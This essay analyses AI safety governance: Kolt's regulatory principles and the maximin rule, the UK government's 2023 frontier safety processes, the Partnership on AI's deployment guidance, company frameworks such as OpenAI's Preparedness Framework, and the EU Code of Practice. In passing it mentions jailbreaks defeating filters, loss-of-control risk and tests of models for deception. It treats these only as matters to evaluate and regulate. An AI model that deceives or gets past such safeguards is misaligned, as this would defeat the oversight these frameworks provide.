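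A trial like this would be much better than asking companies whether they have a reporting procedure. But it would measure information rather than harm, and a report prevents harm only if the developer fixes the flaw before an attacker exploits it. To measure the effect on harm, the policymakers could randomly assign half of a group of similar systems to the bounty scheme and count the security breaches in both halves over the next few years.

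Kolt cites Michael Abramowicz, Ian Ayres and Yair Listokin, who argue that governments should test laws in randomised trials, as researchers test medicines. He also acknowledges an objection by Matthew Wansley, another legal scholar, that such trials may be impracticable or unethical for catastrophic risks and that some harms take decades to appear. The bounty trial avoids the ethical problem because it doesn't expose anyone to a catastrophe for the sake of comparison, but this also means it can't show whether bounties prevent catastrophes.

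### How much weight to give the worst case

Experiments reveal little about the rarest disasters, so regulators need another way to decide about them. Kolt's fifth principle is that cost-benefit analysis should place greater weight on worst-case outcomes. Cost-benefit analysis normally multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability. This fails when the probabilities can't be measured, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

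Kolt favors the maximin rule, which is to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He prefers this to pursuing safety regardless of the downsides, because society also loses something when it gives up a useful technology, and heavy restrictions on AI could slow down research that would make it safer. As an example of the downsides of regulation, he cites a study which found that the EU's data protection law significantly reduced the number of apps on Google Play.

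Suppose a government has to choose between a light rule and a strict rule for AI developers, with these invented payoffs to society:

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Light rule | +10 | −300 |
| Strict rule | +6 | −50 |

Maximin selects the strict rule, because −50 is better than −300. The payoffs in ordinary times and the probability of a catastrophe make no difference. Expected value depends on both. If the probability of a catastrophe is *p* under either rule, the expected values are

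light rule: 10(1 − *p*) − 300*p* = 10 − 310*p*

strict rule: 6(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 6 − 56*p*.

The light and strict rules are worth the same when *p* is 4/254, or about 1.6%. The light rule is better below that and the strict rule above it. At 1%, the light rule is worth 6.9 and the strict rule 5.4. At 2%, the light rule is worth 3.8 and the strict rule 4.9.

Kolt asks for greater weight on the worst case, which is a milder demand than following maximin everywhere. A regulator could do this by multiplying the payoffs in a catastrophe by a weight *w*. The strict rule is then better when *p* exceeds 4/(4 + 250*w*). This threshold is about 0.8% with a weight of 2 and about 0.16% with a weight of 10. As the weight grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero and the result approaches maximin. Kolt does not suggest a weight, so if the chance of a catastrophe were 0.5%, a regulator using a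 weight of 2 and another using a weight of 10 could both follow his principle and choose opposite rules.

Giving the worst case extra weight is also debatable. If −300 already includes everything bad about the catastrophe, doubling it counts the same deaths twice. Kolt's best argument is that people, including lawmakers, tend to overlook unlikely disasters, so extra weight would correct a bias. But this depends on who does the analysis, because officials whose job is to think about catastrophes may exaggerate them and need the opposite correction.

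Kolt takes maximin from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used to head the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein writes that the rule is generally a bad idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he describes four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is either so likely or so terrible that ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favour eliminating it. The third is Knightian uncertainty, and the fourth is a "fat tail", where very bad outcomes are more probable than usual. In the last two, he still urges caution about using maximin if avoiding the danger would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large gains. Maximin also ignores any small chance that a new technology will produce a "miracle".

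Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives an example of maximin going wrong. Maximin would require banning a technology that, compared with a ban, might bring benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a loss of $10 million at worst. He considers maximin most sensible when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and following maximin does not cost too much. The light and strict rules above fit these conditions fairly well, since their worst cases differ by 250 and their ordinary payoffs by only 4.

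Economists have long objected that maximin ignores probabilities and so makes sense only for people with an infinite aversion to risk. For example, one option might almost certainly bring great wealth but carry a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome, while another is certain to be very bad or worse, but never quite as bad as that outcome. Maximin selects the second option, which hardly anyone would want. Sunstein replies that this example includes probabilities, while the rule is meant for cases where there are none.

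Some economists, including Milton Friedman, deny that such cases exist, because we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. A government that chose the strict rule based on expected value would be acting as if the chance of a catastrophe were at least 1.6%. Sunstein points out that an observer could also calculate probabilities from his two dogs' choices, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

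His answer is convincing for cases of complete ignorance, but he thinks such cases are rare. Regulators can often place a probability within a range, which may be enough to choose a rule. If the chance of a catastrophe is between 2% and 5%, the strict rule has the higher expected value throughout the range, so regulators don't need maximin. If the range is 1% to 5%, expected value alone can't determine which rule is better, and the weight given to the worst case becomes important.

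Maximin also needs some limit on which disasters count. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein discusses, would consider only realistic threats, since otherwise anyone could stop a technology by inventing a horrible enough story about it. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for the rule, and the political theorist Jon Elster thought the same of nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look "badly out of date". Even realistic threats may be too numerous, and a society that spent whatever it took to remove one of them could have nothing left for less dreadful but much more likely dangers. Sunstein still concludes that strong protective measures against a real possibility of catastrophe are reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and AI is one of his examples.

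Maximin can be applied without the probability of a catastrophe, but not without an estimate of how well the measure works. It selects the strict rule in the example only because that rule reduces the damage from 300 to 50. If the strict rule had no effect on the damage, society would lose the same 300 plus the 4 the rule costs, and maximin would select the light rule.

Kolt offers no such estimate for any measure he discusses, and he says there is little consensus on which would work. Uuk and colleagues are therefore right that his article contains no systematic assessment. But he presents his principles as groundwork for regulators, and he asks them, among other things, to carry out that assessment.

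## Two voluntary lists from October 2023: the UK government and the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI and the UK government each published a list of safety measures for AI developers shortly before the AI Safety Summit, which the government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Partnership released its guidance on 24 October, and the government released its list on 27 October. Both wrote for developers, whereas Kolt had written for regulators. They went into much more detail than he did, and following their advice was voluntary.

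### The UK government's nine processes

The government had asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is a companion to those policies, meant to help outsiders understand and compare them. It covers nine processes:

- responsible capability scaling: the company decides in advance what it will do if a model becomes dangerous;
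- model evaluations and red teaming: staff and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities and attack them to find weaknesses;
- model reporting and information sharing: the company informs governments, other developers and the public about its models and any incidents;
- security controls: the company protects its models from theft, especially their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it;
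- a reporting structure for vulnerabilities: outsiders can tell the company about flaws;
- identifiers of AI-generated material, such as watermarks;
- research on the risks of AI;
- preventing and monitoring misuse, for example with filters and bans;
- data input controls and audits: the company checks its training data for material that could make a model dangerous.

Many leading companies had already committed to six of these in July 2023. The government added capability scaling, misuse prevention and data controls.

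None of this is compulsory. The government wrote that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and that some measures "may ultimately prove technically infeasible or undesirable". It did not rank the processes, and it thought companies were best placed to decide which ones applied to them. It added in a press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, that best practices for frontier AI safety did not exist yet. These caveats were honest, given how little anyone knew about the measures' effects, but they also meant that a company could skip the expensive measures without contradicting the guidance.

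### Responsible capability scaling step by step

The purpose of responsible capability scaling is to make a company decide how to handle a dangerous ability before it has a finished model that it wants to sell. Suppose a company is about to train a new model and worries that it will let amateurs break into computer networks. With some invented numbers, the steps are:

1. The company assesses the risks before training, before release, and after any change that could make the model more dangerous, such as access to new tools. It tests earlier models, consults experts and considers severe harms even if they are unlikely.
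2. It sets risk thresholds. It might hire amateurs, pick ten test networks that they can't enter unaided, and set the threshold at three break-ins with the model's help.
3. It commits in advance to specific measures at each threshold, such as better protection against theft, a filter for hacking requests and identity checks on customers.
4. After putting the measures in place, it assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains. If the amateurs still get into two networks with the filter on, it may need further measures.
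5. It prepares to pause training or restrict access in case the model reaches the threshold before the measures are ready. For instance, it warns customers that they could lose access.
6. It tells the government when a model reaches a threshold, and again before release. It also shares its methods with other companies.
7. It makes named people accountable for key decisions and lets outsiders verify that it follows its policy.

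The measures should also suit the stage of release. When a model would be dangerous if stolen, the company has to secure it before its own staff start using it. Other models become dangerous only when very many people can use them. The government recommends starting with small or reversible releases, because a company can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

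Thresholds should be specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model has reached them. A count of break-ins meets this requirement. Because abilities can grow a lot between tests, the government also suggests setting a lower threshold as a buffer, perhaps at one network. It concedes that nobody can yet define tests that reliably detect every risk, so companies should also consider expert forecasts and unexpected observations. These may reveal dangers the tests miss, but outsiders will find a judgement about a forecast harder to check than a count.

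The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared the policy of the AI company Anthropic with this part of the guidance. One of the main recommendations in IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* is that companies define verifiable risk thresholds. IAPS tentatively suggests setting the maximum tolerable risk to society somewhere between 0.01% and 0.00000001% a year, and the "broadly acceptable" level about a hundred times lower. The thresholds apply to a model's risk before the company takes any measures.

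If a company sets its threshold at 0.01% a year, or one in 10,000, and considers one in a million acceptable, a model exactly at the threshold needs measures that remove 99% of the risk. Such disasters are too rare for the company to check that figure against real events, so it would have to rely on tests like the one with the amateurs and on assumptions about how well such tests predict real attacks.

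Assessing residual risk therefore depends more than any other step on knowing how well the measures work. The government also suggests that companies report a model's capabilities and risks before and after mitigation, which would let outsiders compare the two, but it doesn't explain how to make the comparison.

Anthropic had gone further in September 2023 than promising to prepare for a pause. Its answer to the government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, describes a commitment to stop scaling up its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments only make sense if other companies match them. This is the competition problem Kolt described, and a voluntary list can't remove it.

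### Checking whether safeguards work

In the part on misuse, the government asks companies to continually assess how well their safeguards work. It suggests using red teaming, random audits of usage logs and information about real-world misuse. It also wants companies to measure how much the safeguards hinder users, for example by sampling blocked requests to see how many were harmless.

A company could use data it already has, from the audits and the samples, to estimate how much misuse a filter catches. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 out of a million requests, and 60% of a sample of the blocked requests were real misuse. The filter has stopped about 600 harmful requests. If an audit of 10,000 allowed requests finds two harmful ones, about 200 got through, so the filter catches roughly 600 out of 800, or 75%. This estimate is very uncertain, because finding two cases in the audit is compatible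 with anything from about 25 to about 700 harmful requests getting through. It also depends on the reviewers recognising misuse.

The government proposes comparing models that have certain safeguards with models that lack them. It wants companies to compare capabilities, efficiency and user ratings, which would show whether the safeguards make a model less useful. A company could also test whether the safeguards prevent misuse by counting how often testers succeed in misusing each version.

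Elsewhere, the government acknowledges that some measures are weak but doesn't ask for similar checks on them. It says that people can get round every known way of identifying AI-generated material, and that skilled people can easily remove some watermarks. It still recommends using several methods together, because they might make deception more expensive.

### How the company policies scored

Six companies published their policies on the same day as the government's list. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the policies in a rapid review for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Fifteen researchers identified 42 practices in the list. For each practice, they gave a company two points if its policy met it, one if it might have, and none if it didn't, for a maximum of 84 points. At least two people checked every score.

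| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Data controls and audits |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | Responsible capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | Responsible capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | Security controls and misuse prevention |

No company met two of the practices: inviting outsiders to assess its training data, and preparing for the worst cases of misuse, including the rapid withdrawal of a model. (A seventh company, Inflection, appears on the UK government's final list of published policies, but the review does not cover it.)

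The scores measure adherence only on paper. The reviewers read what the companies had written, but they did not inspect any company to check that it was true, and they did not look for effects on harm. Some of the lost points may have more to do with the writing than with safety. Anthropic seems to have thought that the questions about data concerned only its users' data, so it left out its training data. Amazon's answer was short, and it lost points for things it didn't mention. On the other hand, every company met the practice of conducting safety research, but the reviewers thought this practice might be too vague.

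The differences in the middle of the table are also tiny. OpenAI's 74% is 62 points and Google DeepMind's 75% is 63, a difference of a single "maybe". Every practice counts equally, although protecting a dangerous model from theft probably matters more than publishing a summary of a risk assessment. The government had also told companies to choose the measures that suited them, so a missing practice is not always a fault.

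The policies and the list came out on the same day, so the review's scores can't show whether the list changed anyone's behaviour. They could still have been useful as a baseline. If somebody had scored the same companies on the same 42 practices a year later, any change would have been some evidence of the list's influence, though companies might have improved for other reasons. Linking the scores to harm would have been harder, because a company that follows the advice on reporting incidents will report more of them and might look less safe than one that doesn't.

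In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, considered most of the government's requests reasonable. But it thought they should have included independent risk assessments. The government does recommend outside evaluation of models, but it leaves the overall risk assessment to the company. MIRI judged none of the companies' policies "close to adequate", though it thought some were much better than others. This is compatible with Anthropic's 82%, since a company can follow most of the list even if the list is not enough to address the danger.

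Later graders have also worked mostly from documents. The review found in 2023 that no company did particularly well at sharing information with governments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 90% for sharing information with industry and governments, and quoted the company's policy in support. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies for a July 2026 report by the Future of Life Institute, relying largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures.

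### The Partnership on AI's grid

The UK government wrote its list for a handful of frontier developers, while the Partnership on AI wanted to cover everyone who trains a foundation model, whether a music generator or one of the most capable systems. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) sets out 22 guidelines. Five cover research and development, six cover the period before release, four cover the period after it, and seven cover effects on society, such as the pay of people who label data. Each guideline has "baseline" practices, and most also have "recommended" ones that go beyond the minimum.

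Not all guidelines apply to every model. On the Partnership's website, a developer first chooses one of three types of model:

- specialised models with a narrow purpose, such as music generators;
- advanced models, which include chatbots, image generators and programs that imitate voices;
- frontier models, which go well beyond the current state of the art.

The developer then chooses one of four types of release. With open access, anyone can download the model's weights. With restricted access, people use the model through an interface that the developer controls. In closed development, only staff and a few outside testers can use the model. A research release is meant to share an idea or a technique rather than a finished product.

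This makes 12 combinations, and the website shows the advice for the one the developer chooses. A specialised model with open access gets 10 of the 22 guidelines, and a frontier model with restricted access gets all 22. Developers who are unsure which type of model they have should choose the more capable type. They should also go through the advice again after a major update.

With a grid like this, the maker of a music generator doesn't have to write plans for a bioweapons emergency. But the categories become outdated quickly. The Partnership on AI says one sign of a frontier model is that its developer lets it execute commands or act directly in the real world. This was unusual in 2023. Many ordinary products now do it, so a developer who applied the website's wording literally would have to treat them all as frontier models.

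The Partnership does not grade its measures by the evidence for them, but its comments on some of them give a rough idea of their maturity. It describes "responsible iteration", which means starting with small models and limited releases, as less explored, and says developers still have to learn how effective it is. It describes reliable third-party auditing as an unsolved problem. Like the UK government, the Partnership wants developers to check their safeguards. In the restricted-access checklist of its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), the baseline includes monitoring how effective the controls are, particularly against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's restrictions.

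### Open and restricted frontier models

The Partnership says that its guidance becomes more extensive as models become more capable and more widely available. A frontier model that anyone can download should therefore have the longest list, but the website offers only two short paragraphs for it. The blogger Tim Boucher, who tried this combination, summed them up as "don't do that". In them, the Partnership advises developers to start with staged releases and restricted access, and adds that open access may become viable later "if adequate safeguards are demonstrated".

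The recommendations are detailed for a developer that keeps the same model behind an interface. Before release, it should test the model, give outside researchers access to it and publish the results. It should filter content, verify who its customers are and limit how much they can use the model. After release, it should watch for misuse, report serious incidents and have criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring the model.

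There is a good reason for the difference, since most of these measures require control over the model, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights. Users can then remove the filters, and the developer can't retire the copies. But a developer that has already decided to publish a frontier model learns almost nothing from the Partnership's guidance about how to do so less dangerously. The Partnership also doesn't explain what would count as demonstrating adequate safeguards, so even a reckless developer could believe it had done so.

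The Partnership expanded its advice on open models in July 2024 in response to public comments, and that November it published checklists for three combinations of model type and release method. The 2023 version addressed only the companies that train models. The new version for open models also assigns duties to those who adapt a model, host it for download or build an application with it. Ten of its 15 measures are meant to prevent misuse, two to detect it and three to respond to it. The emphasis on prevention makes sense, because developers can see little of what happens to a model after people download it.

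Suppose a company releases a voice model openly and a fraudster adapts it to impersonate bank customers. Before the release, the company should have tested whether someone could retrain the model for this. It could also have added a digital fingerprint to make the output traceable. A website that hosts the fraudster's version can remove it or make it harder to find. Developers of applications that use the model can add their own filters and watch for abuse. None of them can do anything about a copy that the fraudster runs on his own computer.

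The Partnership on AI admits this, and it describes difficulties with nearly all of the 15 measures. Determined people may be able to remove fingerprints. Research on safety features that resist removal is at an early stage. A licence that forbids harmful uses is hard to enforce, and it may drive users to models with fewer restrictions, which could reduce investment in the safest ones. Few frameworks mention this last problem, which also arises when blocked users go to another company's product. The Partnership gives no figures for how often any of these failures happens.

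The new checklist for open models covers only the advanced category. For open frontier models, the Partnership again recommended staged releases and restricted access.

### Company staff in the working group

Madhulika Srikumar, who led the Partnership's work on AI safety, ran the project. More than 40 institutions took part. The working group had 15 members, eight of whom worked for companies: Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five came from research institutes and civil society, and two from the Partnership itself. The website includes a disclaimer that the guidance does not represent the views of the contributors or their employers, so taking part did not commit these companies to following it.

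The case for involving companies is that their staff know which measures are practical, and that a company may be more willing to follow advice it helped write. In a November 2024 blog post, *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, the Partnership on AI calls such a process essential for rules that work. Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union, who sat on one of the Partnership's committees, praised the guidance but said new regulation was urgently needed.

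The argument against letting companies help write guidance is that they have an interest in recommending what they already do and leaving out what would constrain them most. The Partnership on AI's guidance contains less about stopping than the UK list. It recommends that companies write their own rules on when not to release a model, but not that they set risk levels in advance at which they would halt development. This omission may reflect the companies' influence, although Anthropic had adopted such a commitment on its own a month earlier.

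The advice on open frontier models was also a mixed result for industry. It went against Meta, which favours open release, but suited the members that sell access to models they keep private. A vice-president at Meta praised the guidance anyway, but she was vice-chair of the Partnership's board, so her praise was not independent. All ten people whose messages of support appear on the website held a position in the Partnership or had helped to write the guidance.

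The UK government showed its document to the companies before publication, but thanked only research institutes, academics and civil society groups for their contributions. Three of these, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also had members in the Partnership's working group. When both lists recommend the same measure, such as letting outsiders test a model before release, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for it than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

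### What became of the two lists

In the press release for the launch, the Partnership on AI (2023) promised an updated version in spring 2024. The update came somewhat late, in the July and November publications. The organisation had also planned yearly case examples of how developers apply the guidance. These could have become a modest evaluation by showing which measures companies found useful and which they dropped. None appears on *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, the web page that lists the organisation's work on the subject. In August 2026 the newest item there was the November 2024 blog post announcing that the organisation would turn to AI agents.

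The UK government also promised to update its list, and in February 2024 its *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* set the end of that year as the deadline. The government changed in July. In January 2026 the list's web page still gave only the original publication date, with a note that the list came from the previous administration. The idea of capability scaling did better than the list, as companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write policies of this kind.

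Nobody appears to have formally measured whether developers who follow either list cause less harm. In the February 2024 paper, the UK government warned that competition between companies might undermine voluntary measures, and it expected that every country would eventually need binding ones. But before passing a law, it wanted to be confident that compulsory measures would significantly reduce risk without holding back innovation too much. It described the voluntary measures as a way to "test and learn what works", but did not say what it would measure or which developers it would compare.

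## Company safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice

A company safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publicly states which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. The UK government called the idea behind these policies responsible capability scaling. Several AI companies began publishing them in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write one, and four more have since joined them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which first proposed these policies, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. At least eight of the 20 companies that made the promise had therefore not yet kept it.

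Lawmakers have since built on these voluntary policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and follow a framework. In the EU, developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the Code requires developers of the most capable models to adopt a framework of this kind.

### What the twelve policies have in common

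METR looked for nine elements in the policies.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Measures against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
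| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out the model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company promises safeguards, but three (Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA) have no capability threshold that would trigger stronger ones. Five don't commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. This is a serious omission because tests may never show that an underperforming model has reached a threshold, even if it is dangerous in use.

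The policies also differ widely in ways the counts don't show. Most deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, while Cohere's concentrates on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores. Microsoft describes its risk levels in words because it wants flexibility while the science is still developing. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a description, but a score on a written exam about viruses may be a poor measure of whether someone could make a virus.

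None of the nine elements is a test of whether the safeguards work, though some companies, including OpenAI, say they will assess theirs.

### How OpenAI's framework works

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework is about "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It works roughly as follows:

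1. OpenAI chooses which abilities to track. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either sudden or irreversible. Three categories qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.
2. For each category it sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help with making a known biological threat. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can make one with laboratory equipment and no human help.
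3. Staff test new models with quick, repeatable tests, and sometimes run deeper studies to check that the quick ones are reliable.
4. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the results, decides whether the model has reached a threshold and recommends safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendations. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.
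6. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them while it is still in development.

OpenAI's definition of High compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Suppose that 20 out of 100 novices complete a dangerous task with a new model, 18 with a rival's current model and 5 with the 2021 tools. The new model adds 15 successes compared with the 2021 tools, but only 2 compared with the rival's model. If the baseline moved every year, each new model could look harmless because the previous one was nearly as dangerous. Google DeepMind also uses a baseline without generative AI. Meta's thresholds depend on how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack, and if Meta counts other companies' models among the alternatives, its thresholds will become harder to reach as those models improve.

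A fixed baseline is useful for deciding when a model needs safeguards, but poor for judging how much harm the safeguards prevent, since the people they block can now use a rival's model instead.

### What the text allows

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examined what OpenAI's framework commits the company to. It used a method from the study of affordances, the actions an object makes possible for its users. In this method, an object can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action, and only demands and refusals leave the user no alternative. For example, a speed bump requests that drivers slow down, because they can ignore it and risk damaging their suspension, while a locked gate refuses to let them through.

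The researchers applied these six verbs to passages about the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee. They also compared the framework's priorities with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. They reached three findings:

- The framework requests some evaluation in three of the 24 categories and some research in three more. It demands none.
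- It encourages OpenAI to release models with a "Medium" ability to cause severe harm.
- It allows the chief executive to release more dangerous models, especially if competitors have done so.

They concluded that the framework does not guarantee any mitigation at all.

The finding about the chief executive has the best support. OpenAI states that its leadership can make decisions without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board can overrule the chief executive, but Coggins and colleagues doubt that it would, since it failed when it publicly tried to hold him to account in 2023. They add that he co-leads the board's safety committee, but their source is the 2024 announcement of the committee's creation, which can't show who was on it a year later.

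The finding about Medium models is weaker, because any policy with a threshold permits what falls below it. OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in its decisions, and Coggins and colleagues interpret this as encouragement to deploy Medium models. It would be better to ask whether the threshold is too high, but they can't answer that with their method.

Covering only three of the 24 categories is also less serious than it sounds, because the list includes environmental harm, inequality and the welfare of AI systems, which a policy on sudden mass casualties would naturally leave out. OpenAI deals with some of the other risks elsewhere. As the researchers acknowledge, it tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, false statements and deception.

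The researchers argue that the framework requires nothing, partly because it is materially only a PDF file. This is true of every company policy, so it doesn't distinguish strict policies from lax ones. A contract is also only a document, and people keep contracts partly because courts enforce them. The researchers say they did not systematically analyse how the framework interacts with regulation.

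Their finding about the chief executive is more important because the Californian law requires a company to comply with its own framework. If the framework lets the chief executive reject safety advice, rejecting it does not put the company in breach.

Reading a policy this closely can show what it leaves the company free to do, but not what the company actually does, because staff may follow a non-binding policy or ignore a binding one. It also can't show whether the safeguards would reduce harm if everyone followed the policy.

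### Promises that depend on competitors

One exception in OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards in a risk category if another developer builds or releases a model that is High or Critical in that category. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

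Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 90% of dangerous requests and a rival's stops 30%. If almost everyone OpenAI blocks goes to the rival, the stricter filter prevents little harm, and relaxing it would do little damage. But OpenAI could then let its filter's rate fall to anything above 30%, so the least careful developer would in effect set the minimum for the others. Coggins and colleagues see the clause as support for the hypothesis that companies will race to the bottom on safety without outside regulation.

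In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. According to GovAI, the company argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. METR's figures for policies with halting conditions predate this change because they count the older version of Anthropic's policy.

The strength of Anthropic's argument depends on the kind of harm. If a criminal can get the same help from another company, a pause by Anthropic alone prevents little misuse. But a lone pause can still reduce the risk of accidents. Suppose two companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing control of a model with disastrous results. The chance of at least one disaster is about 2%. If one company pauses and the other carries on as before, the chance falls to 1%. A lone pause would fail to reduce the danger only if it made the other company more reckless or gave it customers and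 staff that sped up its work. That may happen, but it depends on how competitors respond, so it isn't a reason against every pause.

Coggins and colleagues' criticism of OpenAI's clause also applies to conditional pauses. If each of four companies promises to pause once the other three have paused, all four can keep their word without ever pausing. Such promises work only if someone arranges for all the companies to pause at the same time and checks that they do. On the other hand, a promise is worth little if a company would abandon it under pressure, and the public is better off knowing that in advance.

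Changes like this also make it harder to score companies on whether they keep their promises. A company that makes ten promises and keeps seven scores 70%. If it withdraws the three it broke, it scores 100% without behaving any differently. Graders can avoid this by holding every company to the same list, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues did with the UK government's 42 practices. Even then, reviewers who work mainly from public information, as the Future of Life Institute's did in July 2026, can see a withdrawn promise more easily than a safeguard that has stopped working.

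### The ten commitments of the EU Code

The EU Code sets a common minimum for companies that sign it. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The nine experts who wrote it include Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company that signs the chapter makes ten commitments:

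1. Framework: the company sets risk tiers, describes the measures that each tier calls for, and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. It gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. At least every 12 months after a model's release, it assesses whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it.
2. Identifying risks: the company always considers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also looks for other risks, for example to privacy or infrastructure, and works out how each could lead to harm.
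3. Analysing risks: it tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and keeps monitoring the model after release. The estimate can be as rough as the word "moderate".
4. Deciding whether the risk is acceptable: it compares the model with its tiers, adds a safety margin, and proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable.
5. Safety mitigations: it adopts suitable safeguards, such as filters, training the model to refuse some requests, or releasing it in stages. They have to withstand people who try to defeat them.
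6. Security mitigations: it decides which attackers it needs to keep out and protects the model from them. At a minimum it must consider outsiders, such as a gang of ten professional hackers with a million euros, and disloyal staff.
7. Model report: before release, it explains to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation invalid. It updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.
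8. Responsibility: it assigns people to oversee, manage and monitor the risks and to check that the whole arrangement is adequate. It also gives them enough money, staff and computing power.
9. Serious incidents: it reports to the AI Office within two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.
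10. Records: it keeps technical documentation for at least ten years, and publishes summaries of its framework and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The commitments differ in how much they leave the company to decide. The deadlines for reporting incidents are exact, but the fourth commitment, on which every release depends, sets no maximum level of risk. The company must use measurable risk tiers and justify them, but two companies could accept different levels of risk and both comply.

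Smaller questions of interpretation also remain. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers only the eighth commitment and includes a legal analysis, comparisons with other dangerous industries and a checklist for companies.

### Where companies must show that their measures work

The most direct requirement, in Appendix 3.3, is that companies use their model tests to "assess the effectiveness of their safety mitigations", including under attack. They must consider how far the mitigations work as planned, whether anyone has bypassed or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The more a decision to release a model depends on a mitigation, the more thoroughly the company must test that mitigation.

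Suppose testers give a model 200 hacking tasks. It completes 80 without its filter and 8 with it, a reduction of 90%. The testers then spend a month looking for jailbreaks, after which the filtered model completes 32, only 60% fewer than without the filter. If the company considers 80 unacceptable and 40 acceptable, its whole case for release depends on the filter, and it should use the result from after the month of attacks. If it considered 80 acceptable, it could test the filter less thoroughly.

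Several other provisions add to this requirement:

- Under Appendix 3.1, the tests must be rigorous. The glossary's examples of rigour include large enough samples, checks for statistical significance, controls for other causes, and repeating a test with safeguards of different strength.
- Under Appendix 3.5, qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody suitable.
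- Under Measure 7.3, the company must report a comparison between the risk with its safeguards in place and the risk with the model's full abilities drawn out. It must also describe the safeguards' limitations.
- Under Measure 4.1, the safety margin must allow for safeguards that fail.
- Under Measure 1.3, the company must reassess its framework early if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate, for example because a safeguard has become much less effective.
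- Under Appendix 4.5, the company must check its security with methods such as simulated attacks and rewards for people who find flaws.

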